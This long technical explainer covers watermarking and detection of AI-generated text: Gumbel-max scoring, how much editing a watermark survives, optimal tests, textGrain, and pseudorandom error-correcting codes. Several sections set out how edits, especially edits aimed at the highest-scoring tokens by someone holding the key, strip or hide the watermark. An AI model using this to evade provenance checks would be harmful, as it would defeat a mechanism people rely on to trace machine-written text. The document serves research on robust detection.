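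Pangram flagged 64% of the lightly refined abstracts and none of the originals from the same years. If a model contributes only 5% of the words and those words look like its usual writing, the difference per word shrinks to a twentieth and detection requires about 400 times as much text, which is longer than any essay. Either the models changed more than a few words, or their edits are more distinctive than their ordinary prose.

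The format of the input can limit a detector. The classifier given plain text recognised 32.6% of polished proofs, while a counterpart given the LaTeX source (the typesetting code) recognised 56.0% at the same false-positive rate. Extracting plain text discards formatting that the detector could use as evidence, and changing the score or threshold afterwards cannot restore it.

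## How many watermarked tokens must survive editing?

Replacing the words a model is most likely to produce can defeat a word-probability detector because the detector relies on those words as evidence. An editor without the key can only dilute a watermark, so a long enough text is still detectable if a fixed share of the signals survives, however small.

A test therefore needs enough intact signals to stand out from the noise. For varied text, the number needed grows roughly as the square root of the length, which would be about 100 signals in 10,000 tokens, and it is higher for predictable text.

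### Choosing words with a secret key

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed the Gumbel-max watermark, and OpenAI implemented it internally. The system writes each token in three steps:

1. A hash function combines the secret key with the previous m tokens and produces a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The same inputs always give the same numbers, but to anyone without the key they look random.
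2. The language model computes the probability P of each token as usual.
3. The system writes the token with the largest value of log(U)/P.

Suppose the numbers in the three-word language are 0.5 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.2 for C. The model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so log(U)/P is −1.16 for A, −0.35 for B and −16.1 for C, and the system writes B.

This procedure does not change how often the model uses each token. −log(U)/P behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate P, so the chance that a token has the shortest wait equals its probability. Over many contexts, A is still chosen 60% of the time.

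To check a text, the key holder recomputes the numbers and looks up the one for each token. That number is the token's score, Y, which is 0.9 for the B in the example. The check requires the key, the hash function and the text, but not the model, the prompt or the probabilities.

People who don't know the numbers cannot favour high ones, so the scores of human text are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the words. In watermarked text, the probability that a score is at most r is

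Σ P(w) × r^(1/P(w)), summed over all tokens w.

In the three-word language, this gives an average score of 0.70, compared with 0.5 for human text. The average depends on how much choice the model has. It is 0.67 with two equally likely tokens and 0.56 if one token has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the model is certain of the next token, it picks that token whatever its number is, so the score provides no evidence of a watermark.

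Aaronson's own test adds up −log(1 − Y) over the tokens of a text. In human text, each term has a mean and standard deviation of 1. A human text of 400 tokens totals about 400, and a threshold of 448 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. An unedited watermarked text of the same length in the three-word language totals about 674.

### One edit spoils several scores

Each edit turns the token's own score and the next m scores into noise, because even a small change to a hash function's input produces an unrelated output. As before, if a random share ε of the tokens is edited, the fraction λ that survives is about (1 − ε)^(m+1).

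Li, Ruan and colleagues used a window of m = 5 preceding tokens in their experiments. With that window, editing 10% of the tokens leaves 53% of the scores intact, and editing 20% leaves 26% intact. In the worst case, changing every sixth token would leave none intact.

Insertions and deletions do about the same damage as replacements because the window moves with the text. An extra word near the beginning spoils a few scores and leaves the rest of the text aligned.

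With a shorter window, each edit would destroy fewer scores, but short word sequences recur more often and produce the same numbers each time. The scores then repeat and are no longer independent evidence. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) derives the best scoring rules for Gumbel-max in this case. Li, Ruan and colleagues avoided most of the problem by watermarking a token only when its window had not already occurred in the text.

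This gives the dilution formula from earlier, in which each score comes from watermarked text with probability λ and is otherwise uniform. The formula suits editing a finished draft, because each score depends only on whether its own short stretch of text is intact. However, it treats each score as spoiled separately, whereas real edits spoil several neighbouring scores together.

### Why the number grows with the square root of length

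On Aaronson's test, 400 tokens of human text total 400 on average, with random variation of about 20, the square root of the number of tokens. The watermarked tokens that survive editing must raise the total enough to stand out from that variation. In the three-word language, each surviving token raises it by an average of 0.69. An edited 400-token text therefore needs about 70 surviving tokens to reach the threshold of 448 on average, and the test catches roughly half of the texts with that many.

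For 40,000 tokens, the same false-positive rate requires a total about 467 above the human average, which takes about 680 surviving watermarked tokens. That is only ten times as many as a 400-token text needs, so the share that must survive falls from 17% to 1.7%.

Li, Ruan and colleagues proved that no test can do fundamentally better than this square-root rule, and that predictable text makes the requirement stricter. They measure the randomness of a token by Δ, the probability that the model does not pick its most likely option. They then let both quantities shrink as the text grows:

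λ = n^(−p) and Δ = n^(−q).

A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. If q + 2p is below 1, both error rates of the likelihood-ratio test go to zero as n grows. If q + 2p is above 1, the two error rates of every test based on the scores add up to 1 in the limit, which is no better than guessing. When p exceeds 1/2, fewer than about √n signals survive, and detection is impossible no matter how random the text is.

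The proof measures how far the diluted scores are from uniform by the squared Hellinger distance, which earlier determined the length a test needs. For one token the distance is of the order of λ²Δ, so n tokens provide

nλ²Δ = n^(1 − 2p − q).

This grows without limit when q + 2p is below 1 and shrinks to zero when the sum is above 1. Equivalently, the number of surviving signals must be of larger order than √(n/Δ).

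Tests that add up a fixed score for each token, as nearly all earlier detectors do, stop working after less editing. Li, Ruan and colleagues show that the boundary for these tests is q + p = 1/2 for practically any score that increases with Y. The table gives both limits for a text of 10,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

| q | Randomness Δ | Smallest λ for the best test | Smallest λ for sum tests |
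|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15.8% | 2.5% (251 tokens) | 6.3% (631 tokens) |
| 0.4 | 2.5% | 6.3% (631 tokens) | 39.8% (3,981 tokens) |
| 0.5 | 1% | 10% (1,000 tokens) | 100% (10,000 tokens) |

With a five-token window, a λ of 2.5% corresponds to randomly editing about 46% of the tokens, and a λ of 6.3% to editing about 37%. The two limits are therefore proportionally closer in edits than in surviving signals.

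At a fixed λ and Δ, both kinds of test eventually succeed, and the miss rate falls exponentially with length. When λ is small, the rate of decline is proportional to λ², so halving the surviving fraction quadruples the length of text needed. When m = 5, raising editing from 10% to 20% halves λ, so detection needs roughly four times as much text.

### Predictable text and the weakness of sums

Predictable text is hard to watermark even before anyone edits it. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, derive the limit for any watermark that leaves the model's output distribution unchanged. Take one particular text x. A person might write x too, so if the false-positive rate must stay below α for every possible writer, the detector can flag x for at most a share α of keys. The power that x contributes is therefore at most α, and also at most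 the probability that the model writes x. Adding up over all texts gives

power ≤ Σ min(P(x), α).

For example, suppose a model answers a factual question with the same sentence 90% of the time, and its other answers are all rare. With α = 1%, no such watermark can have power above 11%.

Sum tests handle longer predictable text badly because the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens. Suppose the model gives one token probability 1 − Δ and another probability Δ at every position. The likelier token is nearly always chosen, so its score is almost uniformly distributed. The other token is chosen only when its number is very high, typically within about Δ of 1. The watermark therefore mainly produces a slight excess of scores in a narrow band just below 1.

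Counting the scores in that band gives an excess of about nλΔ, against random variation of √(nΔ). This test succeeds when λ is well above 1/√(nΔ), which is the optimal boundary. Adding up all the scores gives an excess of the same order, but the random variation comes from all n tokens and is about √n. For this test to succeed, λ must be well above 1/(Δ√n), which gives the stricter boundary q + p = 1/2.

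For 10,000 tokens with Δ = 1% and half of the signals intact, the average excess over human text in each statistic is as follows.

| Statistic | Excess, in standard deviations of human text |
|---|---|
| Number of scores above 0.99 | 3.2 |
| Sum of −log(1 − Y), Aaronson's score | 2.4 |
| Sum of log(Y) | 1.0 |

Aaronson's score is nearly as good as counting because −log(1 − Y) rises steeply near 1, which gives extra weight to the top band. This weighting improves the sum test by only a logarithmic factor, which does not move the test's boundary but makes a large difference at realistic lengths.

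### A test that tries every cut-off

The counting test above needs a cut-off, and the best one depends on Δ, which the checker doesn't know. Li, Ruan and colleagues solve this with a truncated goodness-of-fit test. Goodness-of-fit tests compare the whole distribution of measurements with the expected distribution.

The test converts each score to a p-value, 1 − Y, the probability that a human token would score at least that high. In human text, a share r of the p-values should be at or below r, for every r between 0 and 1. The test computes the actual share at each cut-off r, measures how far it exceeds r, and keeps the largest discrepancy. If that discrepancy passes a threshold, the test attributes the text to the watermarked model.

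There are several ways to measure the discrepancy, which Li, Ruan and colleagues index by a number s. With s = 2, the test is equivalent to higher criticism, a method that David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed in 2004 for finding a weak signal in a small, unknown share of many measurements. Higher criticism expresses the excess at each cut-off in standard deviations,

√n × (actual share − r) / √(r(1 − r)),

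and takes the maximum over r. In the example with Δ = 1%, half-intact text has on average 132 scores above 0.99, compared with 100 in human text. At the cut-off r = 0.01, the formula gives 3.2, the same figure as in the table.

"Truncated" means that the search leaves out the smallest p-values. In a human text of n tokens, there is about a 1% chance that the smallest p-value is below 1/(100n), and one such token is enough to push the maximum to about 10. Without truncation, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would need a threshold near 10 and would miss weaker signals. In 1,000 simulated human texts of 10,000 tokens each, the largest values were around 4 with truncation and above 15 without it.

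Unlike the likelihood-ratio test, which needs λ and the model's probabilities at every position, this test needs neither. Its threshold depends only on how uniform random numbers behave, so the checker can find it by simulation for any length of text. The search over cut-offs finds the band where the excess is clearest, whatever combination of editing and predictability produced it.

Searching so many cut-offs raises the threshold, because one of them may show a large excess by chance. But for human text the maximum grows only as √(2 log log n), about 2.1 at 10,000 tokens and 2.3 at a million. The excess in watermarked text grows as a power of n whenever q + 2p is below 1, so it eventually exceeds the threshold. Li, Ruan and colleagues use this to prove that the test works up to the optimal boundary.

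For 10,000 tokens with Δ = 1%, the theoretical minimum λ for detection is 10% with an optimal test and 100% with sum tests. The paper's simulations are consistent with this: higher criticism detected 96.5% of texts when λ was 15.8%, but only 8.7% when λ was 1%.

They also prove that, for fixed λ and Δ, untruncated versions of the test with s between 0 and 1 achieve the fastest possible exponential decline in misses for the least favourable next-token probabilities. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) proposes a different test and proves that it is close to optimal among detectors without access to the model if the next-token distributions are drawn independently from a single source.

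### The boundary is a scaling law

The square-root rule describes how the number of watermarked tokens that must survive grows with the length of the text. It does not give an exact number, because the theorem holds vocabulary size fixed as the text grows, and one step of the proof contains a constant proportional to that size. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, has about 50,000 tokens.

In an extreme case, all 50,000 tokens are equally likely at every position. Each surviving watermarked token has the highest of 50,000 numbers, so its p-value is typically about 1/50,000. A text of 10,000 human tokens has, on average, only 0.6 p-values below 3/50,000. A test that flags texts with at least four such p-values has a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. It catches about 99% of texts in which just five watermarked tokens survive, whereas the square-root rule would suggest that about 100 are needed.

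No useful model chooses its words that freely, but many positions in ordinary prose have dozens of plausible continuations. The number of watermarked tokens that must survive in varied text may therefore be lower than √n at the lengths people care about. Li, Ruan and colleagues used a vocabulary of only five tokens when they simulated the boundary of their test, so the close match they found doesn't show how accurate the rule is for real vocabularies.

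### A newer watermark has a stricter limit

The boundary also depends on the watermark. With Gumbel-max, the key and the context determine the next token, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer. textGrain, a recent scheme introduced to comply with European Union rules on labelling AI-generated content, leaves part of the choice to fresh randomness.

textGrain sorts the vocabulary into blocks and uses the key to fill a table of random numbers, with a row for each block and a fixed number of columns. The key also selects a column, and the system then favours blocks with high numbers in that column. A cap called the entropy budget limits how much the key can influence the choice.

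Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that with a fixed number of columns and a budget that doesn't shrink, the boundary for every test is q + p = 1/2. At 10,000 tokens and q = 0.2, about 6.3% of the signals must survive, compared with 2.5% for Gumbel-max.

textGrain's columns cause the loss. With Gumbel-max, an unlikely token is chosen only if its number is within about Δ of 1, which produces the narrow band of high scores that a counting test exploits. In textGrain, a block's number is mostly compared with the same block's numbers in the other columns. With ten columns, even a very unlikely block needs only a number in roughly the top tenth, so the evidence is spread over a much wider band. A counting test therefore has no advantage, and the simple sum test proposed for textGrain reaches the boundary.

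Adding columns makes detection easier, up to about 1/Δ columns, but it also increases the computation needed to generate each token. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a small example of a different watermark that preserves the same amount of fresh randomness and is detectable where textGrain is not. Keeping some randomness in the model's answers therefore doesn't necessarily make a watermark more fragile.

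### How much editing did real texts tolerate?

Li, Ruan and colleagues tested the methods on text from two small language models, OPT-1.3B and Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B. In the experiment described earlier, OPT-1.3B continued news articles at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are, and this setting made the text fairly predictable. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms reduced the power of existing tests by about 23 points at a false-positive rate of 1%. With a five-token window, editing 5% of the tokens spoils about 26% of the scores, which helps explain why such light editing had such a large effect.

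Temperature mattered more than the choice of test. At a temperature of 0.1, existing tests missed about 60% of unedited 400-token texts, while the best version of the truncated test missed about 30%. At 0.7, nearly all the tests missed only about 1% of 50-token texts. The truncated test did best on predictable text, as the theory suggests, but on edited text at 0.7 it missed an average of about two percentage points more than Aaronson's test.

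To measure how much editing each test could tolerate, they asked the models to recite 100 well-known poems and to write new ones in the same style, this time at a temperature of 1. They then made more and more random edits until the test no longer detected the watermark. For OPT-1.3B, the table shows the average share of tokens they could edit before detection failed, again at a false-positive rate of 1%. The truncated test is the version with s = 2.

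| Task and type of edit | Sum of log(Y) | Aaronson's test | Truncated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited poem, substitution | 25.0% | 38.0% | 39.5% |
| Recited poem, insertion | 26.5% | 44.1% | 45.6% |
| Recited poem, deletion | 23.2% | 41.9% | 42.7% |
| New poem, substitution | 24.7% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| New poem, insertion | 25.5% | 41.7% | 43.1% |
| New poem, deletion | 26.4% | 41.0% | 42.4% |

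The truncated test's limits ranged from about 37% to 46% across its three versions. It improves on Aaronson's test by at most 1.5 points, and both do far better than the sum of log(Y). Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore comes from giving high scores enough weight, which Aaronson's sum already does. These limits are averages for random edits, so they don't guarantee that a particular text will survive that much editing.

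The substitution results also suggest that the square-root rule overestimates how many scores must survive in varied text. Randomly substituting 39% of the tokens leaves about 5% of the scores intact. The test used 200 tokens, so it still detected the watermark with about ten intact scores, fewer than the 14 that √200 would suggest.

*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared the truncated test with seven older goodness-of-fit tests and found that no test was best in every setting. At a temperature of 0.3, the best sum test missed 15.1% of unedited 400-token texts with a Gumbel-max watermark, the truncated test missed 5.7% and the chi-squared test missed 2.9%. At 200 tokens, the truncated test missed 21.0% and the best sum test 18.5%.

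Part of the advantage of goodness-of-fit tests at low temperatures comes from repetition. Models repeat themselves more when their choices are less random, and repeated phrases produce repeated scores, which the tests detect as a departure from uniformity. This evidence is less trustworthy than the watermark, because a person who repeats a refrain or a legal formula also produces repeated scores. He, Shang and colleagues found false-positive rates between 0.4% and 1.5% for Gumbel-max on ordinary human web text, close to the intended 1%, but the rate could be higher on very repetitive human writing. Scoring only the first occurrence of each window, as textGrain's official software does, removes both this risk and the extra detection power that repetition provides.

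### Edits aimed at the strongest signals

The dilution formula fails when an editor has the key and the hash function and can pick out the highest-scoring tokens. In the same news texts, replacing the highest-scoring 5% of tokens left existing tests with less than half the power they had after random synonym edits.

After an editor removes the highest scores, the remaining scores no longer follow a mixture of uniform and watermarked scores. Dilution produces such a mixture, in which high scores are always at least as common as in human text. Removing the highest scores can make high scores rarer than in human text, so the edits remove evidence from the tokens they change and also offset evidence elsewhere in the record.

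Aaronson's test is especially vulnerable because it gives the most weight to those tokens. Even in text with no watermark, the top 5% of scores average 4 each, compared with 1 for a typical token. Replacing them with ordinary scores lowers the total of a 400-token text by about 60, more than the 48 points between the human average and the threshold. The loss is greater in watermarked text because its top scores are higher still.

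He, Shang and colleagues simulated stronger versions of these edits by replacing the highest 30% or 50% of the scores with random numbers. The table compares power at a false-positive rate of 1%. Kuiper's test is an older goodness-of-fit test that checks for both excesses and shortages of scores. SynthID is a Google watermark. The texts were generated at a temperature of 1 and were 250 tokens long for deletions and 300 for the other edits.

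| Watermark and edit | Best sum test | Truncated test | Kuiper's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, 20% of words deleted | 99.5% | 99.6% | 94.0% |
| Gumbel-max, 20% replaced by synonyms | 99.5% | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| Gumbel-max, strongest 30% overwritten | 97.6% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Gumbel-max, strongest 50% overwritten | 62.0% | 65.3% | 85.4% |
| SynthID, 20% of words deleted | 94.0% | 92.2% | 83.1% |
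| SynthID, 20% replaced by synonyms | 94.5% | 94.1% | 84.7% |
| SynthID, strongest 30% overwritten | 83.4% | 85.2% | 99.9% |
| SynthID, strongest 50% overwritten | 5.5% | 16.2% | 99.9% |

The truncated test detects only an excess of high scores, so it fails, as the sum tests do, when the editor removes the high-scoring tokens. Kuiper's test does well in that case because it also detects the resulting shortage of high scores. But it is weaker against ordinary deletions and synonyms, so an operator who keeps the key secret has little reason to use it.

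The simulation also understates the damage from targeted editing. Overwriting a score changes only that score, whereas replacing a token would spoil up to five more scores with a five-token window. Kuiper's test succeeds only because these edits leave the scores visibly non-uniform. Someone with the key could, in principle, choose edits that make the scores look uniform again, and then no test based on the scores could distinguish the text from human writing.

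## Can a watermark be built to survive a guaranteed fraction of edits?

The results for Gumbel-max assume that edits fall at random, or at least without regard to signal strength. A guarantee against every editor with a given budget must also cover the worst placement, such as changing every sixth token when the window is five tokens long. A shorter window would limit the damage, but outsiders could then notice that a repeated context always leads to the same choice.

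Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, describe this tradeoff for text written in bits. A watermark with a window of ℓ bits tolerates an error rate well below 1/ℓ, and its outputs begin to show correlations after about 2^(ℓ/2) samples. A 20-bit window therefore tolerates an error rate well under 5%, and correlations begin to appear after about 1,000 samples. They avoid the tradeoff by replacing the window with a pseudorandom error-correcting code.

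### A codeword that looks like noise

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a string of symbols, so that a receiver can still recognise the string after some symbols change. The resulting string is a codeword. Redundancy is a pattern, and a visible pattern would give the watermark away. A pseudorandom code therefore has to meet three conditions:

- Without the key, no efficient program can tell codewords from random strings, even after seeing many of them.
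- With the key, a detector recognises a codeword after a bounded amount of change.
- The detector almost never flags a string that someone wrote independently of the key.

In Christ and Gunn's construction, the key is a list of small sets of bit positions. The encoder picks a random string in which the bits in each set add up to an even number, then flips a few bits as noise. In an unrelated string, about half the sets have an even sum. The detector flags a string if clearly more than half the sets do.

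Flipped bits weaken this excess but don't remove it. If each bit flips with probability f and each set has t positions, a set keeps its even sum with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2f)^t / 2.

The table applies the formula to sets of ten positions. The last column gives the number of sets needed for the excess to reach three standard deviations, assuming the sets are independent.

| Bits flipped | Sets with an even sum | Sets needed |
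|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.4% | 780 |
| 25% | 50.05% | 9.4 million |
| 40% | 50.000005% | 860 trillion |

A codeword needs more bits than it has independent sets, so surviving heavy editing requires very long codewords. Smaller sets would allow shorter ones. With three positions per set, a watermark would need only about 580 sets to survive having 25% of its bits flipped. But there are only 166 million ways to choose three positions from 1,000, so an outsider could test them all. Choosing ten positions makes this much harder, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to do it.

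Christ and Gunn let the size of the sets grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length. This keeps the excess detectable and makes the search infeasible for any polynomial-time program. Their proof that codewords look random uses a strong form of learning parity with noise, a standard assumption that noisy solutions to random linear equations look random to efficient programs. Under that assumption, there is a code that survives any fixed share of flipped bits below one half.

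### Why one half is the limit

If every bit flips independently with probability 1/2, the result is a uniformly random string whatever the codeword was, so nothing remains to detect. An editor who replaces bits with random bits must replace all of them to get this result, because each random bit has a 1/2 chance of matching the original.

No binary code can guarantee detection after an editor flips half the bits, if the editor chooses which ones. Given any fixed string and its opposite, in which every bit is flipped, each codeword differs from at least one of the two in at most half its positions. The editor can therefore turn any codeword into one of these strings by flipping at most half its bits. The detector must not flag either string, because neither depends on the key. Larger alphabets allow a higher limit because two unrelated strings then agree in fewer positions.

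### The model makes errors too

The system watermarks text by using the codeword in place of the model's random draws. Suppose the model would write a 1 with probability 0.3. If the codeword bit is 1, the system writes a 1 with probability 0.6, and if the bit is 0, it always writes a 0. Codeword bits look like fair coin tosses, so a 1 still appears 30% of the time, and the text agrees with the codeword 80% of the time.

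If the model would write a 1 with probability 0.01, the bit it writes matches the codeword only 51% of the time. Predictable text therefore differs from the codeword in many places before anyone edits it. If 40% of the bits are already wrong, an editor who knows the codeword can reach the one-half limit by changing another 10%. So a watermark needs a code that survives error rates close to one half, and the watermark tolerates far fewer edits than the code tolerates errors.

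### Insertions and deletions

A single deleted bit shifts every later bit by one position, so most of the secret sets point to the wrong bits. Christ and Gunn's watermark tolerates deletions only if they occur at random and the text has few repeated words.

*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2025) solves the problem by making the order of the symbols irrelevant. Each symbol stands for a position in a hidden binary codeword, and the positions that appear in the text are the ones that hold a 1. For example, the codeword 01101001 has 1s at positions 2, 3, 5 and 8, so the text could be 5, 2, 8, 3, 2. Deleting the 8 changes only one bit of the codeword, and replacing it with a 1 changes only two.

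A codeword of n bits needs about 0.69n symbols, because that many random draws miss about half the positions. In Golowich and Moitra's scheme, the key randomly assigns several symbols to each position. An editor without the key then cannot tell which position a replacement symbol stands for, and about half the replacements stand for a position that already holds a 1. With enough symbols per position, the code survives any fixed share of insertions, deletions and substitutions below 100%.

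The watermark built from this code has three conditions:

1. The text's entropy, a measure of how much choice the model has, must be at least a fixed share of the maximum. If only a vanishing share of tokens involved any choice, an editor could replace exactly those.
2. The vocabulary must grow as a power of the code's length.
3. There must be functions that depend on only about log n of their n input bits and still look random when someone sees their values at random inputs. This is a weaker assumption than Christ and Gunn's.

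Under these conditions, the watermark survives a constant fraction of edits, proportional to the square of the entropy share. One factor of the entropy share arises because the model's own errors leave only a small margin for edits, and the other because an editor can concentrate edits in the passages that contain the entropy.

### How large is the constant?

"Constant" means only that the fraction does not shrink as the text grows. Let u be the text's entropy as a share of the maximum. The constants in Golowich and Moitra's proof limit the edits to less than u²/864 of the tokens, which is about one in 860 at maximum entropy (u = 1) and one in 3,500 at u = 0.5. Even in the best case, a code of length 100 would need a vocabulary of at least 10⁴⁴ symbols, while GPT-2 has about 50,000. Golowich and Moitra suggest treating groups of tokens as single symbols, and groups of ten would be large enough.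 But if the groups have a fixed size, inserting one token would shift the boundaries of every later group.

A later construction, from *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025), removes the vocabulary condition. It writes each codeword in binary as a series of pairs, each containing a position and a value. The values come from a random low-degree polynomial, and the key scrambles them. To check a string, the detector reads every short stretch, lists all the pairs within a few edits of it, and looks for a polynomial that passes through enough of the listed values. Limited editing can ruin only some of the pairs, and an unrelated string almost never contains enough pairs that fit one polynomial.

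This code survives any edits to up to 1 in 400 bits, even if the editor knows the key. The watermark based on it is guaranteed to survive edits to a much smaller fraction, about (u/8)⁷, where u is now the entropy per bit of text. Even at u = 1, the maximum, that is less than one edit in two million bits, and the factors left out of this expression lower the figure further. Christ and colleagues put realistic text at about one bit of entropy per word, and a word takes many bits to write, so u is well below 1 in practice. They leave a better exponent and a faster detector as open problems.

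The proof also depends on a new assumption, the permuted codes conjecture, which holds that shuffling the positions of noisy codewords and relabelling their symbols with a secret key makes them look random. As evidence, Christ and colleagues show that the conjecture follows from an existing one, and that it is false in general if the noise, the shuffling or the relabelling is removed.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, return to the older assumptions and keep the binary alphabet. They use a random mapping that turns k insertions or deletions into at most about k² substitutions, which an ordinary pseudorandom code can then handle. Because of this squaring, their binary code survives only n^(1−c) edits in n bits, for a constant c above zero. With c = 1/2, that is 100 edits in 10,000 bits but 1,000 in a million, so the guaranteed fraction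 falls with length. In return, the developer can publish the encoding procedure without revealing how to recognise its output.

The table compares what the codes survive, before the model adds its own errors.

| Code | Symbols | Edits covered | Guaranteed share | May the editor know the key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | Binary | Substitutions | Any fixed share below 1/2 | No |
| Golowich and Moitra | Very large alphabet | All | Any fixed share below 1 | No |
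| Christ and colleagues | Binary | All | 1/400 | Yes |
| Huang, Li and colleagues | Binary | All | Shrinks with length | No |

### A guarantee compared with dilution

These figures are lower than the 39% of tokens that random substitutions had to change before the Gumbel-max test failed on poems, but the 39% is an average. The dilution model likewise describes only a typical pattern of damage.

A code's guarantee covers every editing rule within the budget, including rules that depend on the text. With Christ and Gunn's code and Golowich and Moitra's, a rule fails to remove the signal, except with negligible probability, as long as it was chosen without knowledge of the key. Someone who later learned the key might still find a damaging edit. The 2025 code of Christ and colleagues has a stronger guarantee. For nearly every codeword, the detector recognises every version an editor could produce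 within the budget, even if the editor knows the key or has unlimited computing power.

Against an editor without the key, the older design also has a simple guarantee. With a five-token window, each edit spoils at most six Gumbel-max scores, so editing 1% of the tokens leaves at least 94% of the scores intact, wherever the edits fall. The proofs for both edit-robust watermarks cover only a smaller fraction of edits. An operator who only wants to survive ordinary revision therefore gains little from the edit-robust watermarks at present. Their advantages are that no efficient program can tell the watermarked model from the original, even after many queries, and that in the 2025 version the operator can share the detection key without weakening the guarantee.

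### Designing the watermark and the test together

The codes prove that a watermark can survive some guaranteed fraction of edits, but they don't show how large that fraction could be. *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) addresses that question by choosing the watermark and the test jointly. The key used to generate a text also determines a rejection region, which is the set of texts the detector will flag. A good watermark makes the region likely to contain the model's text and unlikely to contain any text written independently of the key.

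To include editing, they draw an arrow from text y to text z whenever the editor may turn y into z. If the watermark is to protect y, the region must contain every text that y has an arrow to. Let P(y) be the model's probability of writing y, and w(y) the share of those occasions on which the watermark protects it. The best design maximises the power,

Σ P(y)w(y), summed over all texts y,

subject to the condition that, for every text z,

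Σ P(y)w(y) ≤ α, summed over the texts y that the editor can turn into z.

The condition limits false positives, since a person might also write z. Both expressions are linear in w, so this is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The editor may know the region, as in the strongest guarantee for codes. Without editing, the solution has power Σ min(P(y), α), the limit He, Liu and colleagues derived.

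Suppose the model writes 100 bits, all 2¹⁰⁰ strings are equally likely, and the editor may flip up to c bits. By symmetry, every string gets the same w, and the condition becomes

w × (probability of at most c heads in 100 coin tosses) ≤ α.

At α = 1%, the power is 100% for budgets of up to 37 bits. It falls to 95% at 38 bits, 5.4% at 45 and 1.9% at 50. For 1,000 bits, the watermark keeps full power up to a budget of about 462. The guaranteed share approaches one half as the text grows, so the limit on binary codes can also nearly be reached in this ideal case. The constants in the proofs above are therefore small partly because the detector must be efficient and work without access to the model, and partly because of the proofs themselves.

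The linear program is a benchmark that nobody could compute for real prose, because it has one variable for every possible text. The detector would also need the model and the prompt to reconstruct the region.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues do give a usable formula for length, but only for unedited text with independent tokens. If h is the average entropy per token, the number of tokens needed is proportional to

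(ln(1/h)/h) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/β)).

The guarantees for earlier watermark designs required a text length proportional to 1/h². Leaving out constants and error terms, an entropy of h = 0.01 requires about 460 tokens under the new formula and 10,000 under the old one. The new formula requires fewer because a text becomes easy to watermark once the model has made a few unlikely choices, which occur about once every ln(1/h)/h tokens. The gap resembles the earlier one between the best test for Gumbel-max and tests that add up scores, so a better test alone can provide part of the improvement.

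They also measured how many tokens were needed to detect a watermark in text from Llama-2-7B-chat, with a false-positive rate of 2%. At a temperature of 1, their watermark needed 15 tokens on average and Aaronson's needed 93. At a temperature of 0.3, the averages were 60.5 and 890. Their detector had access to the model, and the comparison included no editing, so it doesn't show how many tokens an edit-resistant version would need.

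### Rewriting without a budget

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2024) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark survives an editor who can keep rewriting a text indefinitely while checking that its quality holds up. The proof assumes that the editor can get from any response to a random one of the same quality. The proofs that a watermark can survive edits instead limit how far the edited text may be from the original.

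The linear program shows why that difference is decisive. If the editor can turn every text into the same text z, the condition for z covers everything the model might write, and the power of any watermark is at most α. Golowich and Moitra accept this limit and note that a determined person could also train a model without a watermark. They intend their guarantee to cover edits by people who want to improve a text, or who have little time or money to hide its origin.

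## Does it matter where in the text the rewriting falls?

Guarantees for watermark codes hold wherever the edits fall, including the worst placement. Actual revision follows a pattern, such as changing scattered words or replacing whole paragraphs, and that pattern can determine whether a watermark remains detectable.

Suppose an editor rewrites half of a 10,000-token text that has a Gumbel-max watermark with a five-token window. If the edits fall at random, about 156 of the scores, or (1/2)^6 of them, stay intact. If the editor rewrites the first half in one piece, 4,995 scores stay intact, because only the first five tokens of the second half lose theirs.

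The arrangement also affects how easily a detector can find the scores that survive.

### Scattered and consecutive survivors

Suppose that token scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that their mean is 0 for human or spoiled tokens and 1 for intact ones. The sum over 10,000 human tokens has a standard deviation of 100, so a false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 233. For a power of 90%, the mean sum must be 128 above that threshold, so the text needs about 360 intact tokens, wherever they are. Random rewriting leaves only 156, which gives a power of about 22%.

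A scan looks for one intact block. For every run of consecutive tokens, it divides the sum of the scores by the square root of the run's length, and takes the largest result. In human text, each result is a standard normal variable, and the largest of roughly n such variables is about √(2 ln n), or 4.29 for 10,000 tokens. A block of L intact tokens scores √L on average, so detecting it 90% of the time requires √L to be about 4.29 + 1.28, which makes L about 31 tokens.

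This figure is slightly too low because √(2 ln n) is only the leading term of the threshold, and using that term alone would produce more than 1% false positives. Dividing the 1% equally among all the possible blocks gives a safe threshold. If the block's length is known, there are about 10,000 possible positions, the threshold is 4.75, and the block needs 36 tokens. If the length is unknown, there are about 50 million possible blocks, the threshold rises to 6.25, and the block needs 57 tokens. Both thresholds are higher than necessary because overlapping blocks have similar scores.

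Even 57 tokens in a row are less than a sixth of the 360 that the sum test needs, so it would catch a text with such a block only about 4% of the time. The gap between the two tests widens as the text gets longer. In a text of a million tokens, the sum test needs about 3,600 intact tokens, while the leading-order figure for the scan rises only from 31 to 43.

An operator who doesn't know whether the tokens are scattered or in a block can run both tests, allowing each a false-positive rate of 0.5%. This raises the number of tokens needed from about 360 to 386 if they are scattered, and from 57 to 58 if they form a block of unknown length.

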